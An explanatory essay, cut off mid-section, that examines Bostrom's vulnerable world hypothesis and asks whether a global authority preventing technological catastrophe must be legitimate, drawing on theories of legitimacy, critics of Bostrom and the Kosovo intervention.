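# Must a Global Authority That Prevents Technological Catastrophe Be Legitimate?

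## What is a vulnerable world, and what does legitimacy mean?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if invention continues, it will at some point produce something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals and at governing states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

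Political philosophers have long asked what makes authority legitimate, that is, what gives a king, a parliament or an international body the right to issue and enforce orders. The question bears on Bostrom's argument because, taken to its end, the argument would lead to a power able to stop almost any person or state. He remarks in passing that such a power need not be able to do its work by fully legitimate means alone. Whether it must still be legitimate depends on what the danger is and on what "legitimate" means.

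### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He does say that European advances in ocean travel and warfare were something like a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia. Balls cannot be put back in the urn, because people cannot un-invent things.

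His main example is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb that uses one turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. In the altered history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. What could Szilard, or a government that believed him, have done about it?

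Secrecy would fail first. Szilard could persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but it could not explain the closure in public, and some of the physicists it had shut out would eventually guess the reason. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Confiscation would do little better. A state could ban the making of glass and seize batteries, but shards of old glass would remain for decades, and no civilisation can give up metal. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would destroy cities. Bostrom's story ends with abandoned cities, paid informers, police raids on private homes and on-the-spot execution for possessing forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars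 with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

The story is invented and is no evidence that any such technology exists. It does show that nuclear weapons are difficult to make because of a fact of physics, which nobody chose and nobody knew before doing the research.

### The hypothesis itself

In its exact form, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world order with three features:

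1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people and intercept them reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out an illegal act, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
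3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no government stands above the states. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree, and he finds some of it within states as well as between them, because even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Societies can live with that as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

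Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. The first threshold is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

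This threshold is very high but well short of human extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes that would remove it. He supposes that someone who distrusts government surveillance would still favour much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

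Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is conditional and does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since a world that changed enough in time would escape.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible dangers by the way in which the harm comes about, because the remedy depends on it.

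"Easy nukes" is the model for what he calls a **Type-1** vulnerability, in which a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion contains about 8,000 such people, and each can act alone. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count as a civilisational vulnerability. A bomb of a few kilotons that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not count, since most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that took the same effort but could kill billions from a single release certainly would.

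In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive. By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to strike back after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find, and this made striking first unattractive. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would then survive more or less intact, or might believe it would, and each would know that the other was making the same calculation. Even ordinary leaders could then start a war out of fear.

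**Type-2b** covers harms that no single actor could cause. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. Everyone who drives a car or fells a tree does a tiny amount of damage for a small private gain, and together they ruin the planet. He also imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, that would avert disaster only where the saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

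In the last category, **Type-0**, people use a technology that carries a hidden risk and, through bad luck, cause a disaster that nobody intended. In "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, and destroys the Earth. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put the chance close to zero, but their analysis could be wrong. Scientists calculated that the American "Castle Bravo" bomb test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in it would not contribute. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which the actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. If they took a known risk because they feared that a rival would get there first, the case belongs under Type-2a.

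### Policing, governance, or both

Bostrom calls the world "stabilised" against a vulnerability once it has left the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that keeps that vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. He considers four ways to achieve this. He rejects a complete halt to technological development as unrealistic and so damaging that it would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 dangers, where a handful of destroyers may be enough. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by something like 5 or 10 per cent. The other two options are preventive policing and global governance, and the type of vulnerability determines which is needed, or whether both are.

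| Type | Example | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Essential | Needed where some states will not police their own populations |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | Of doubtful help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Needed only where the harmful acts are hard to observe or control | Needed to make every state do its part |
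| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | No particular role | No particular role; greater caution could help |

The Type-0 case is more complicated than its row shows, because caution by the first developer helps only if less careful developers don't rush in afterward, and keeping them out is a coordination problem.

The cases that call for both remedies matter most for legitimacy. If one person could release a pathogen that would kill billions, every state would have to monitor its people closely enough to prevent it, and a single refusal would leave everyone exposed. Even if a state refused because its constitution protects privacy, and was admirable in other respects, Bostrom would regard it as a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. A global authority able to deal with such dangers must therefore be able to coerce decent governments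 as well as vicious ones.

Bostrom illustrates the policing side with the "High-tech Panopticon", which echoes Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software classifies the wearer's activity in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom reckons that if the cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person per year, all of humanity could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The 140 dollars is a supposed future price, not an estimate of today's cost. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name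 to remind readers of everything else such a system could do.

Governments also could not safely wait to build this capability. If a blogger explained how to turn a recent laboratory result into a weapon, they might have only hours or days to respond. Bostrom suggests that states might develop the capability in advance and hold most of it in reserve, but he concedes that this would create a standing risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

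A *stabilising capacity* is the ability to reliably achieve stabilisation, whoever holds it and however they use it. A *stabilising authority* is a body that holds such a capacity over the whole world and claims the right to use it.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should set up such a body. He finds a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh, and he leaves the weighing to others. The drawbacks he mentions include despots whom no rebellion could remove and a world government permanently captured by a pernicious ideology. He also mentions in passing that some people might see a global institution as less legitimate than their own state.

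### Four words to keep apart

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) open *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* by distinguishing between being legitimate and being perceived as legitimate. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, by which they mean the right to make rules and use penalties or rewards to get others to keep them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if most people believe it has that right, whether or not it does. A good opinion survey could establish whether people believe that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has the right to rule. But people who argue over the WTO's legitimacy typically want to know whether it really has that right, which a survey can't establish.

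The first of these is *normative legitimacy*, and "legitimacy" without an adjective means this from here on. The second is *perceived legitimacy*, which social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, often just call "legitimacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that people may believe in a political order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. He cared about such beliefs because they explain why an order in which people have faith is more stable than one they go along with from self-interest or habit. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), a discussion of work by the American constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, points out that anyone can report such a belief without sharing it. A historian who thinks a dynasty had no right to the throne can still record that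 its subjects thought it did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three senses of a right to rule. The weakest is a liberty, which means that the ruler does no wrong in issuing and enforcing orders, though nobody need have a duty to obey. The second is a power to impose duties, so that a new speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a new moral duty. The fullest adds a claim on the subjects, who owe obedience to the ruler. Buchanan and Keohane ask for something in between. Officials must be morally justified in making and enforcing the rules, and the people subject to the rules must have "content-independent" reasons to follow them or at least not to get in the way. Such reasons hold whether or not the particular rule is a good one. For example, a club member who has agreed to keep the club's rules has a reason to keep even the silly ones.

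*Legality* is conformity with the law in force. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, Fallon (2005) treats legal legitimacy as distinct from sociological and moral legitimacy, though it partly overlaps with them. The difference between legality and legitimacy is easy to see in international bodies. These bodies get their legal standing from treaties, and so from the consent of states. But few theorists, if any, think that this consent is enough to justify a body's authority, as Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*. Many of the governments that sign treaties are not democratic, and the results mostly fall on people rather than governments.

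*Justification* is the broadest of the four words. An act or an institution is justified if it is good, or at least permissible, on balance. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a standard of justification, since he chose it by asking when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to the cure. The political philosopher A. John Simmons holds that a state must be justified to be legitimate, but that justification is not enough. Buchanan, writing alone in 2002, instead defined a legitimate body as one that is "morally justified in wielding political power". That definition rules out asking whether a world power that is justified in using force might still lack legitimacy. Keeping the two words apart leaves that question open, but it is a choice of vocabulary and does not settle which theory is correct.

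The example of a road accident is enough to distinguish all four. Two cars have collided at a junction after dark, and the traffic lights are out. A woman walking past steps into the road and starts directing traffic. She does it well, and cars that would have hit the wreck stop or go round it.

Her conduct is plainly justified, since it may save lives and delays each driver by a minute or two. It may also be illegal. If only the police may direct traffic in this town, she is breaking the law however well she does the job. Now suppose she puts on a fluorescent jacket from a nearby car, and drivers obey more promptly because they take her for an official. The jacket has increased her perceived legitimacy without giving her any new right.

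Suppose a passer-by is directing traffic around a wreck. Does she have a right to be obeyed? A driver who cannot see past the wreck has good reason to stop when she raises her hand, but perhaps only because her signal is good evidence that a lorry is coming. Another driver can see that the road is empty. If he too ought to wait, just because she has signalled, then she has some authority over him. If he may drive on, she is only a helpful passer-by. People will disagree about whether he should wait because they hold different views about where a right to rule comes from.

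Then a police officer arrives and takes over. The law authorizes him to direct traffic, the drivers accept him, and most people would say he has a right to direct them. He then carelessly waves a van into the blocked lane. That order is unjustified, but one bad order does not end his authority. In another town, the ruler might issue a valid decree putting his nephew in sole charge of the junction, and the nephew might let through whoever paid him. The nephew would be acting within the law, but he would have a right to direct the drivers under very few theories of the right to rule.

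## Why is legitimacy not part of the definition of a stabilising capacity?

Bostrom argues for stronger policing and stronger global governance, but only for limited purposes. In policing, he supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. In global governance, he supports the ability to settle the few conflicts between states that could end in devastation, such as by preventing war between great powers or controlling a race to develop a black-ball technology.

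He then says that this global ability need not extend to making states cooperate on lesser matters, or to stabilising the world "using only fully legitimate means". He grants that both might be attractive for other reasons, but says that taking the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously does not by itself require either. His example is a superpower so dominant that, in a dire enough emergency, it could impose a stabilisation scheme on the rest of the world by itself. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, that would "theoretically be satisfactory".

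The passage is only three sentences long, and readers can easily take more from it than it contains.

### The scope of "only"

Bostrom denies that the hypothesis requires the ability to stabilise the world without ever using a measure that falls short of full legitimacy. He does not claim that all the measures would be illegitimate, or that anyone should choose an illegitimate measure where a legitimate one would do.

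Suppose every nuclear power except one freely signs a disarmament treaty, under which inspectors work in the open and a court hears complaints. The last state refuses to sign, and the others send inspectors in by force, with no legal basis. Because of that one operation, the scheme does not rely only on fully legitimate means. Bostrom's sentence therefore covers it as well as more extreme schemes, such as one in which a single country's secret police run every laboratory in the world at gunpoint.

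The word "fully" widens the range further, since a measure may fall only slightly short of full legitimacy. An example might be an inspection rule adopted by a vote in which small states had little say. The word "capacity" also matters, because a body that would need illegitimate means in the worst case might never face that case.

Bostrom does not define "legitimate means". A measure could be illegitimate because it is unlawful, because it is of a kind that is normally wrong, or because it is wrong in the case at hand. His point holds in all three senses, but it is much easier to accept in the first two. A forced inspection, for example, could break international law and still be right. In the third sense, the capacity would include acts that are wrong even in the emergency.

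### Why only the weaker demand follows

A power might be able to stabilise the world only by force or fraud. Being able to stabilise it legitimately is therefore a stronger condition than being able to stabilise it at all, and an argument that the world needs a stabilising capacity does not show that it needs one that can be exercised legitimately.

The vulnerable world hypothesis supports the weaker definition, which leaves out legitimacy. The hypothesis concerns what will happen unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition, and none of the three features that define that condition concerns anyone's right to rule. A perfectly policed world has left the condition whether a despot or a federation of democracies polices it.

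Leaving legitimacy out of the definition keeps the hypothesis a claim about what would prevent a catastrophe. If Bostrom had said that the world leaves the default condition only by acquiring a reliable *and legitimate* way of solving global problems, the hypothesis would have been that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless someone governs it legitimately. That claim is much less plausible, because a tyranny that stopped every attack would be a counterexample.

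Getting from "the world needs a stabilising capacity" to "the world needs a legitimate one" requires a further premise. It could be factual (no illegitimate power would work for long) or moral (no illegitimate power would be permissible). Either may be true, but neither is part of the hypothesis. The hypothesis also gives no reason to prefer illegitimate means, because a legitimate capacity that worked equally well would meet the same need.

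### The superpower held in reserve

The superpower example is about who acts more than how they act. A dominant state might stabilise the world gently, by sending inspectors and buying up dangerous materials. But it would still be deciding for everyone else without their agreement, and it might have no right to do so.

Bostrom returns to this kind of power in note 54, which accompanies a passage about timing. In that passage, he warns against relying on states to cooperate spontaneously once a danger is clear. They would need time to explain the problem, negotiate and set up institutions. Hold-outs can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. In the note, Bostrom concedes that one actor might impose a solution faster, but only if it could impose its will on the whole world single-handedly. If such an actor exists,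 he adds, a "weak or latent" form of global governance is presumably already in place.

A dominant superpower is thus one form of global governance. For Bostrom, governance depends on what someone can make others do, whether or not a treaty or parliament backs it. The superpower has a stabilising capacity as soon as it can impose its scheme, even if it never does. It becomes a stabilising authority only if it also claims the right to use that capacity.

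The dominance would have to be extreme. Being the only country with the most destructive weapon is evidently not enough to impose one's will on the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945, but it either could not or chose not to prevent the Soviet Union from building and testing its own bomb within four years of the war's end.

Even overwhelming military power would be too slow against some dangers. In Bostrom's case of the blogger with a weapon recipe, a superpower that could defeat any army could not find one person in a foreign laboratory in time unless it or the local government was already watching. Against a fast-moving Type-1 danger, the reserve power would therefore have to include surveillance inside other countries in ordinary times. A power that steps in only when disaster is near would work better against a threatened nuclear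 war than against an easily made pathogen.

More recent work on artificial intelligence also discusses such a power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways in which explosive technological and economic growth could lead to a global government. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, making it the "de facto world government", or the major powers could agree on stronger institutions. Bostrom likewise describes a regime based on either "unilateral hegemonic strength" or multilateral institutions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, cites Bostrom beside the question of how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. That question matters for legitimacy because two capacities might work equally well while one coerces far fewer people, and the hypothesis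 gives no reason to prefer either.

### A definition, a cause or a moral requirement

Suppose a company builds a dam above a town, and the law requires planning permission. Whether the dam holds depends on the concrete and the rock, so permission is not part of what it means for a dam to hold. Getting permission could still help the dam hold, if the inspectors who had to approve the plans found a crack in the foundations. And the company could have a duty to get permission even if the dam would be just as sound without it.

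Legitimacy could likewise be part of the definition of a stabilising capacity, a cause of its success, or a moral requirement. Bostrom denies only that it is part of the definition. His definitions leave open the factual question of whether a power that people reject could keep working reliably. He also leaves open the moral question of whether anyone may build or use such a power.

Bostrom leaves open the moral question of whether anyone may hold a power that would be enough to prevent a disaster. Showing that the power would be enough does not answer it, just as showing that a dam would hold does not show that a company may build it. He says almost nothing about the possible downsides of surveillance and global governance, partly because they are already well known, and he asks readers not to infer that the arguments against them are weak. He offers a pro tanto reason for such a power,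 which other considerations could outweigh.

He is not entirely neutral, however, because he counts the hypothesis as a reason for a decisive global regime even if that regime rests on the strength of a single power. Someone who cares a great deal about legitimacy can accept that this is a reason and still think stronger reasons outweigh it. But someone who thinks certain wrongs should never be weighed against benefits will object to the weighing itself, whatever the result.

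### What illegitimate means would add

A calculation makes the choice clearer. The figures are invented and purely illustrative.

Suppose the risk of devastation is 10 per cent if the world does nothing. A stabilising capacity limited to legitimate means would cut it to 3 per cent, and an unrestricted one to 0.5 per cent. If devastation were the only danger, the unrestricted capacity would be better by 2.5 percentage points. But a power that is allowed to do anything might also become a tyranny. Suppose that tyranny would be exactly as bad as devastation, and that we count only the extra risk of it that the unrestricted capacity carries compared with the limited one.

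| Extra risk of tyranny | Unrestricted capacity: total risk | Limited capacity: total risk | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5% | 3% | Unrestricted |
| 2.5 points | 3% | 3% | Neither |
| 4 points | 4.5% | 3% | Limited |

The unrestricted capacity therefore loses its advantage once it adds more than 2.5 points of risk. The break-even point falls to 1.25 if the tyranny would be twice as bad as devastation, and rises to 5 if the tyranny would be half as bad.

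In this example, the limited capacity removes 7 of the 9.5 points of risk that the unrestricted one would remove, so illegitimate means add only 2.5. Stories like "easy nukes" can lead readers to compare drastic measures with no measures at all, which on these figures would make illegitimate means look almost four times as valuable as they are. The advantage of the unrestricted capacity depends on the figures. If legitimate means cut the risk only from 10 per cent to 9, it would be 8.5 points.

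Doubt about the hypothesis also shrinks the margin. Bostrom says the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If the danger were half as likely, the three figures would become 5, 1.5 and 0.25 per cent, and the advantage of the unrestricted capacity would fall to 1.25 points. The risk of tyranny would not fall, because the surveillance system and the forces behind it would exist even if no one ever drew a black ball.

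Bostrom thinks the risk of tyranny could be lower than critics fear. A well-meant surveillance project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so make totalitarianism less likely on balance. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which the system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He leaves open how likely this is to work. Both suggestions are reasons to start early and build in checks, which the designers of a limited capacity could do just as well.

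The calculation is also incomplete because it counts legitimacy only as protection against tyranny. Suppose a superpower takes over a peaceful country's laboratories, no catastrophe happens, and the superpower leaves. Foreigners have still overruled the people of that country in their own affairs. If that wrongs them, it does so however well things turn out, and the table does not account for it. At best, the calculation would help to show that the takeover was justified, but not that the superpower had a right to rule.

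### Does Bostrom advocate surveillance?

Several critics think Bostrom does more than describe what stabilisation would take. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, criticises how researchers study existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. They read Bostrom as arguing for "the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems", which an authoritarian state might take over. They say that some people will find this solution appealing and others appalling, and that nobody should assume the risk of such a takeover is acceptable before people with different moral views have deliberated about it. They also ask who gets to make such recommendations and who gets to choose between them.

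Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, discuss Bostrom more briefly but in stronger terms. They say he advocates urgent and exceptional measures, and they treat his paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically accepting security thinking may lead. They draw on securitisation theory, according to which presenting something as a threat to survival also makes a case for steps outside normal politics. A threat is direct and close at hand, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain, so if governments may take exceptional measures against mere risks, there is no obvious point at which they would have to stop. Hobson and Corry fear that the result could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

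Milan Ćirković defends Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* and counts Hobson and Corry among those who have misunderstood him. On his reading, Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. Something like the High-tech Panopticon would be necessary only if the world turned out to be sufficiently unlucky.

The text supports Ćirković on the main point. A doctor who tells a patient that only amputation would stop gangrene if it set in has not recommended amputation. Bostrom suggests starting with far milder steps: background checks on staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, stricter checks on biotechnology suppliers' customers, and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored companies instead of on privately owned machines.

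But Bostrom did make the claim that his critics object to. His paper appeared in a policy journal, beneath a list of "policy implications". One of these is that a general ability to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology exists. This is still a claim about what would be necessary, and Bostrom does not say that preventing catastrophe would justify such surveillance. Even so, a government that wanted the system for other reasons could use his argument to support it.

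The superpower in Bostrom's example is to act only in a "sufficiently dire emergency", but Bostrom does not say who would judge whether an emergency was dire enough. If the superpower judges for itself, the condition is no real limit on what it may do. Hobson and Corry similarly warn that, in security politics, whoever is sovereign decides what counts as humanity and how to protect it.

### Could milder measures be enough?

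If the danger is not real, or if legitimate measures can remove it, nobody has to choose between safety and legitimacy. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the danger in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which predates the journal version of Bostrom's paper. He grants that Bostrom does not claim that the world is in fact vulnerable. But many people in technology were saying then that small groups could do more and more damage, and Hanson had not yet seen anyone produce data showing such a trend over time, whether for guns, germs or computer hacking.

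He quotes two people on the matter. Kevin Kelly wrote in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are, which rose ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

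These observations are evidence against the idea that the world had been growing steadily more vulnerable up to 2018, but they are much weaker evidence against the possibility of a sudden discovery. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a chart of the damage that individuals could do would have been flat until the week someone tried the method with the glass and the battery. Bostrom can also point to groups that had the motive and lacked only the means, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. But none of this makes the hypothesis probable, because we would expect a flat chart in a safe world too.

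Hanson has another objection, which applies even if the danger is real. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he suspects that extreme and unlikely scenarios similarly make bad policy. For every such scenario that calls for more government, there may be one that calls for less, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He would like researchers to look as hard for unfamiliar dangers of governance as Bostrom has looked for unfamiliar benefits. Such research would try to estimate the extra risk of tyranny in the calculation above, which Bostrom's paper does not estimate.

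Ćirković takes the danger seriously but thinks that Bostrom overlooks other remedies. Bostrom mostly treats invention as a blind draw from the urn. Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies depend on which others and where the dangerous ones lie. He remarks that a car looks hopelessly complicated to its owner, but a good mechanic has a rough map of it in his head and knows which parts are likely to fail. With a similar map of technology, people could avoid black balls before drawing them.

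His other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He suggests that totalitarianism produces a significant share of the people in it. He takes his name for this effect from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the scientist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could defeat its own purpose, because heavier policing would slide towards totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and make the world more vulnerable. His evidence is the novel and the scholarly literature on totalitarian regimes, and he doesn't estimate how many people the effect would add. He presents both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework.

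Bostrom's paper contains some replies. He allows for clues about what is in the urn, and he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. But he notes that studying a risk can increase it by revealing dangerous information, and good information about which technologies are black balls would help anyone looking for one. And a smaller apocalyptic residual could still be large enough to cause a catastrophe.

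A map would not stop anybody by itself, either. Every country would have to avoid the dangerous research it showed, and a country that refused would raise the same problem as one that refused to monitor its citizens. Measures of this kind reduce the number of cases in which safety and legitimacy conflict. If, in the earlier example, they enabled the legitimate capacity to cut the risk of devastation to 1 per cent instead of 3, the unrestricted capacity's advantage would drop from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5. The conflict would remain for any danger that nobody had foreseen or that some state refused to help control.

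## Can an authority be legitimate if all its means are illegitimate?

Bostrom's remark concerns a power that might sometimes need to use illegitimate means. In the extreme case, all of a power's means are illegitimate. Whether such a power could have a right to rule depends on why its means are illegitimate and on where a right to rule comes from.

It helps to judge whether a ruler has the right to rule (its *standing*) separately from whether the particular things it does are permissible (its *conduct*). The officer who carelessly waved a van into a blocked lane kept his standing despite his bad conduct. A ruler can also conduct itself well without having standing. David Copp (1999), in *The Idea of a Legitimate State*, imagines a drug cartel that overthrows an elected government and writes a new constitution. The cartel had no right to give orders when it was a criminal gang, and seizing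 the state has not given it one, even if its judges turn out to be fair.

One careless order is an easy case, but a body whose standing looks good and whose conduct is bad throughout is harder to judge. Suppose 170 governments sign a treaty that bans work on a pathogen able to kill billions. The treaty lists the forbidden strains and creates a world inspectorate to enforce the ban and decide whether it covers doubtful strains. Surveys find that most people in most countries approve of the inspectorate, which gives it perceived legitimacy. But it has never held an open inspection or published a decision. Its agents break into laboratories at night and copy the files. When they find forbidden work, they threaten the scientist or her family until she destroys it.

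### Unlawful means

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to drive its forces out of the province of Kosovo, where they were persecuting ethnic Albanians. The UN Security Council had not authorised the campaign. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, whose members came from eleven countries, analysed the conflict. In October 2000, it concluded unanimously that the intervention was illegal but politically and morally legitimate, according to *In progress at UNHQ* (2000), the United Nations' record of the press briefing on the commission's report.

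The intervention was clearly illegal, because the UN Charter required the Security Council's consent. The commission argued that it was legitimate because it had been unavoidable. Diplomacy had been exhausted, and both sides were bent on a conflict that threatened a humanitarian catastrophe and instability throughout the Balkans. Richard Falk, a member of the commission, blamed part of the gap between law and legitimacy on the veto. Russia and China did not want the Council to respond, so other governments had to choose between obeying the law and stopping the persecution.

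The commission wanted to close this gap. It listed 11 conditions for justified humanitarian intervention that would apply to sanctions and embargoes as well as military force. It proposed that the UN General Assembly adopt such conditions in a declaration, and hoped a Charter amendment would eventually follow.

One objection is that verdicts like this let politics override law. If powerful states may break the law whenever they think their cause is good enough, the law restrains only weak states. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, had raised a similar worry before the war. He asked: if each state may judge its own right to intervene, wouldn't the world have to accept Hitler's claim to be defending the Sudeten Germans, or the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan?

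The political theorist Arthur Applbaum, in *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom*, answers that it would not. A person being mugged may defend herself without a court order, but a court need not believe everyone who pleads self-defence. Likewise, others can check a state's judgement against the facts and hold the state to account. Applbaum also distinguishes a moral principle from an institutional rule. A rule that always requires the Council's approval will prevent some justified rescues, and a rule that allows intervention to stop an imminent disaster will give some aggressors a pretext. Lawmakers should weigh these harms against each other, but a principle about when intervention is right can be true even if people will misuse it.

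Applbaum's reply works for a single act considered on its own. It works less well for the commission's verdict, because the commission said the question mattered partly because Kosovo might become a precedent. A published verdict that later governments will cite has some of the effects of a rule, so its likely misuse counts against it. Carl Tham, the commission's co-chairman, saw this danger and wanted a framework that would make it hard to disguise other aims as humanitarian intervention.

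The verdict is also weaker evidence of a right to rule than its wording suggests. NATO fought one war and did not claim a general right to police the world. The war's being unavoidable is a reason to call it justified. As with NATO's war, an unlawful measure by the inspectorate can be permissible. Even if all its measures are unlawful, it does not follow that the inspectorate has no right to rule. That conclusion would need a moral argument because, as Applbaum says, legality is not part of the meaning of legitimacy.

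It matters which law the agents break. If they break only the burglary laws of a state sheltering a forbidden laboratory, their position resembles NATO's. If they break the treaty that created the inspectorate, they are using powers that nobody gave them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, international law requires states to follow a treaty body's directives only when the directives fall within that body's powers.

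### Means that are normally wrong

All governments do things that would be wrong if private people did them, such as locking up a thief for two years. Patrick Taylor Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, points out that even a state's everyday work involves coercion or the threat of it. The state collects taxes, enforces contracts, seizes property and guards borders.

If using such measures were enough to destroy a right to rule, no government would have one. Some anarchists accept that conclusion, but those who reject it think that something about a legitimate ruler can make imprisonment or taxation permissible. In this second sense, an authority could be legitimate even though all its means were illegitimate, because its legitimacy might be what makes those means permissible for it to use.

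The inspectorate's night-time entries are therefore not enough to condemn it. In many countries, the police may secretly enter a building to plant a microphone with a judge's approval. Threats are not enough either, since every criminal law threatens punishment. The threats against the scientist's family are much harder to defend, because her relatives have done nothing wrong.

So we can't tell whether the inspectorate is legitimate just by counting its wrongful measures, because whether a particular break-in is wrong may depend on whether the inspectorate has a right to rule. (An emergency might also make a break-in permissible for anyone, even without that right.) We therefore have to ask where the inspectorate's right to rule could come from.

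### Where the inspectorate's right could come from

Consent is one possible source of legitimacy. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) separates justifying the state from showing that a particular state is legitimate. Justifying the state means showing, against the anarchist, that some achievable kind of state would be morally permissible and better than having no state. A particular state's legitimacy depends instead on its actual history with its subjects. Simmons takes this idea from John Locke, who held that political power is legitimate only where the subjects have freely consented to it, and only while the ruler stays within the terms of their consent.

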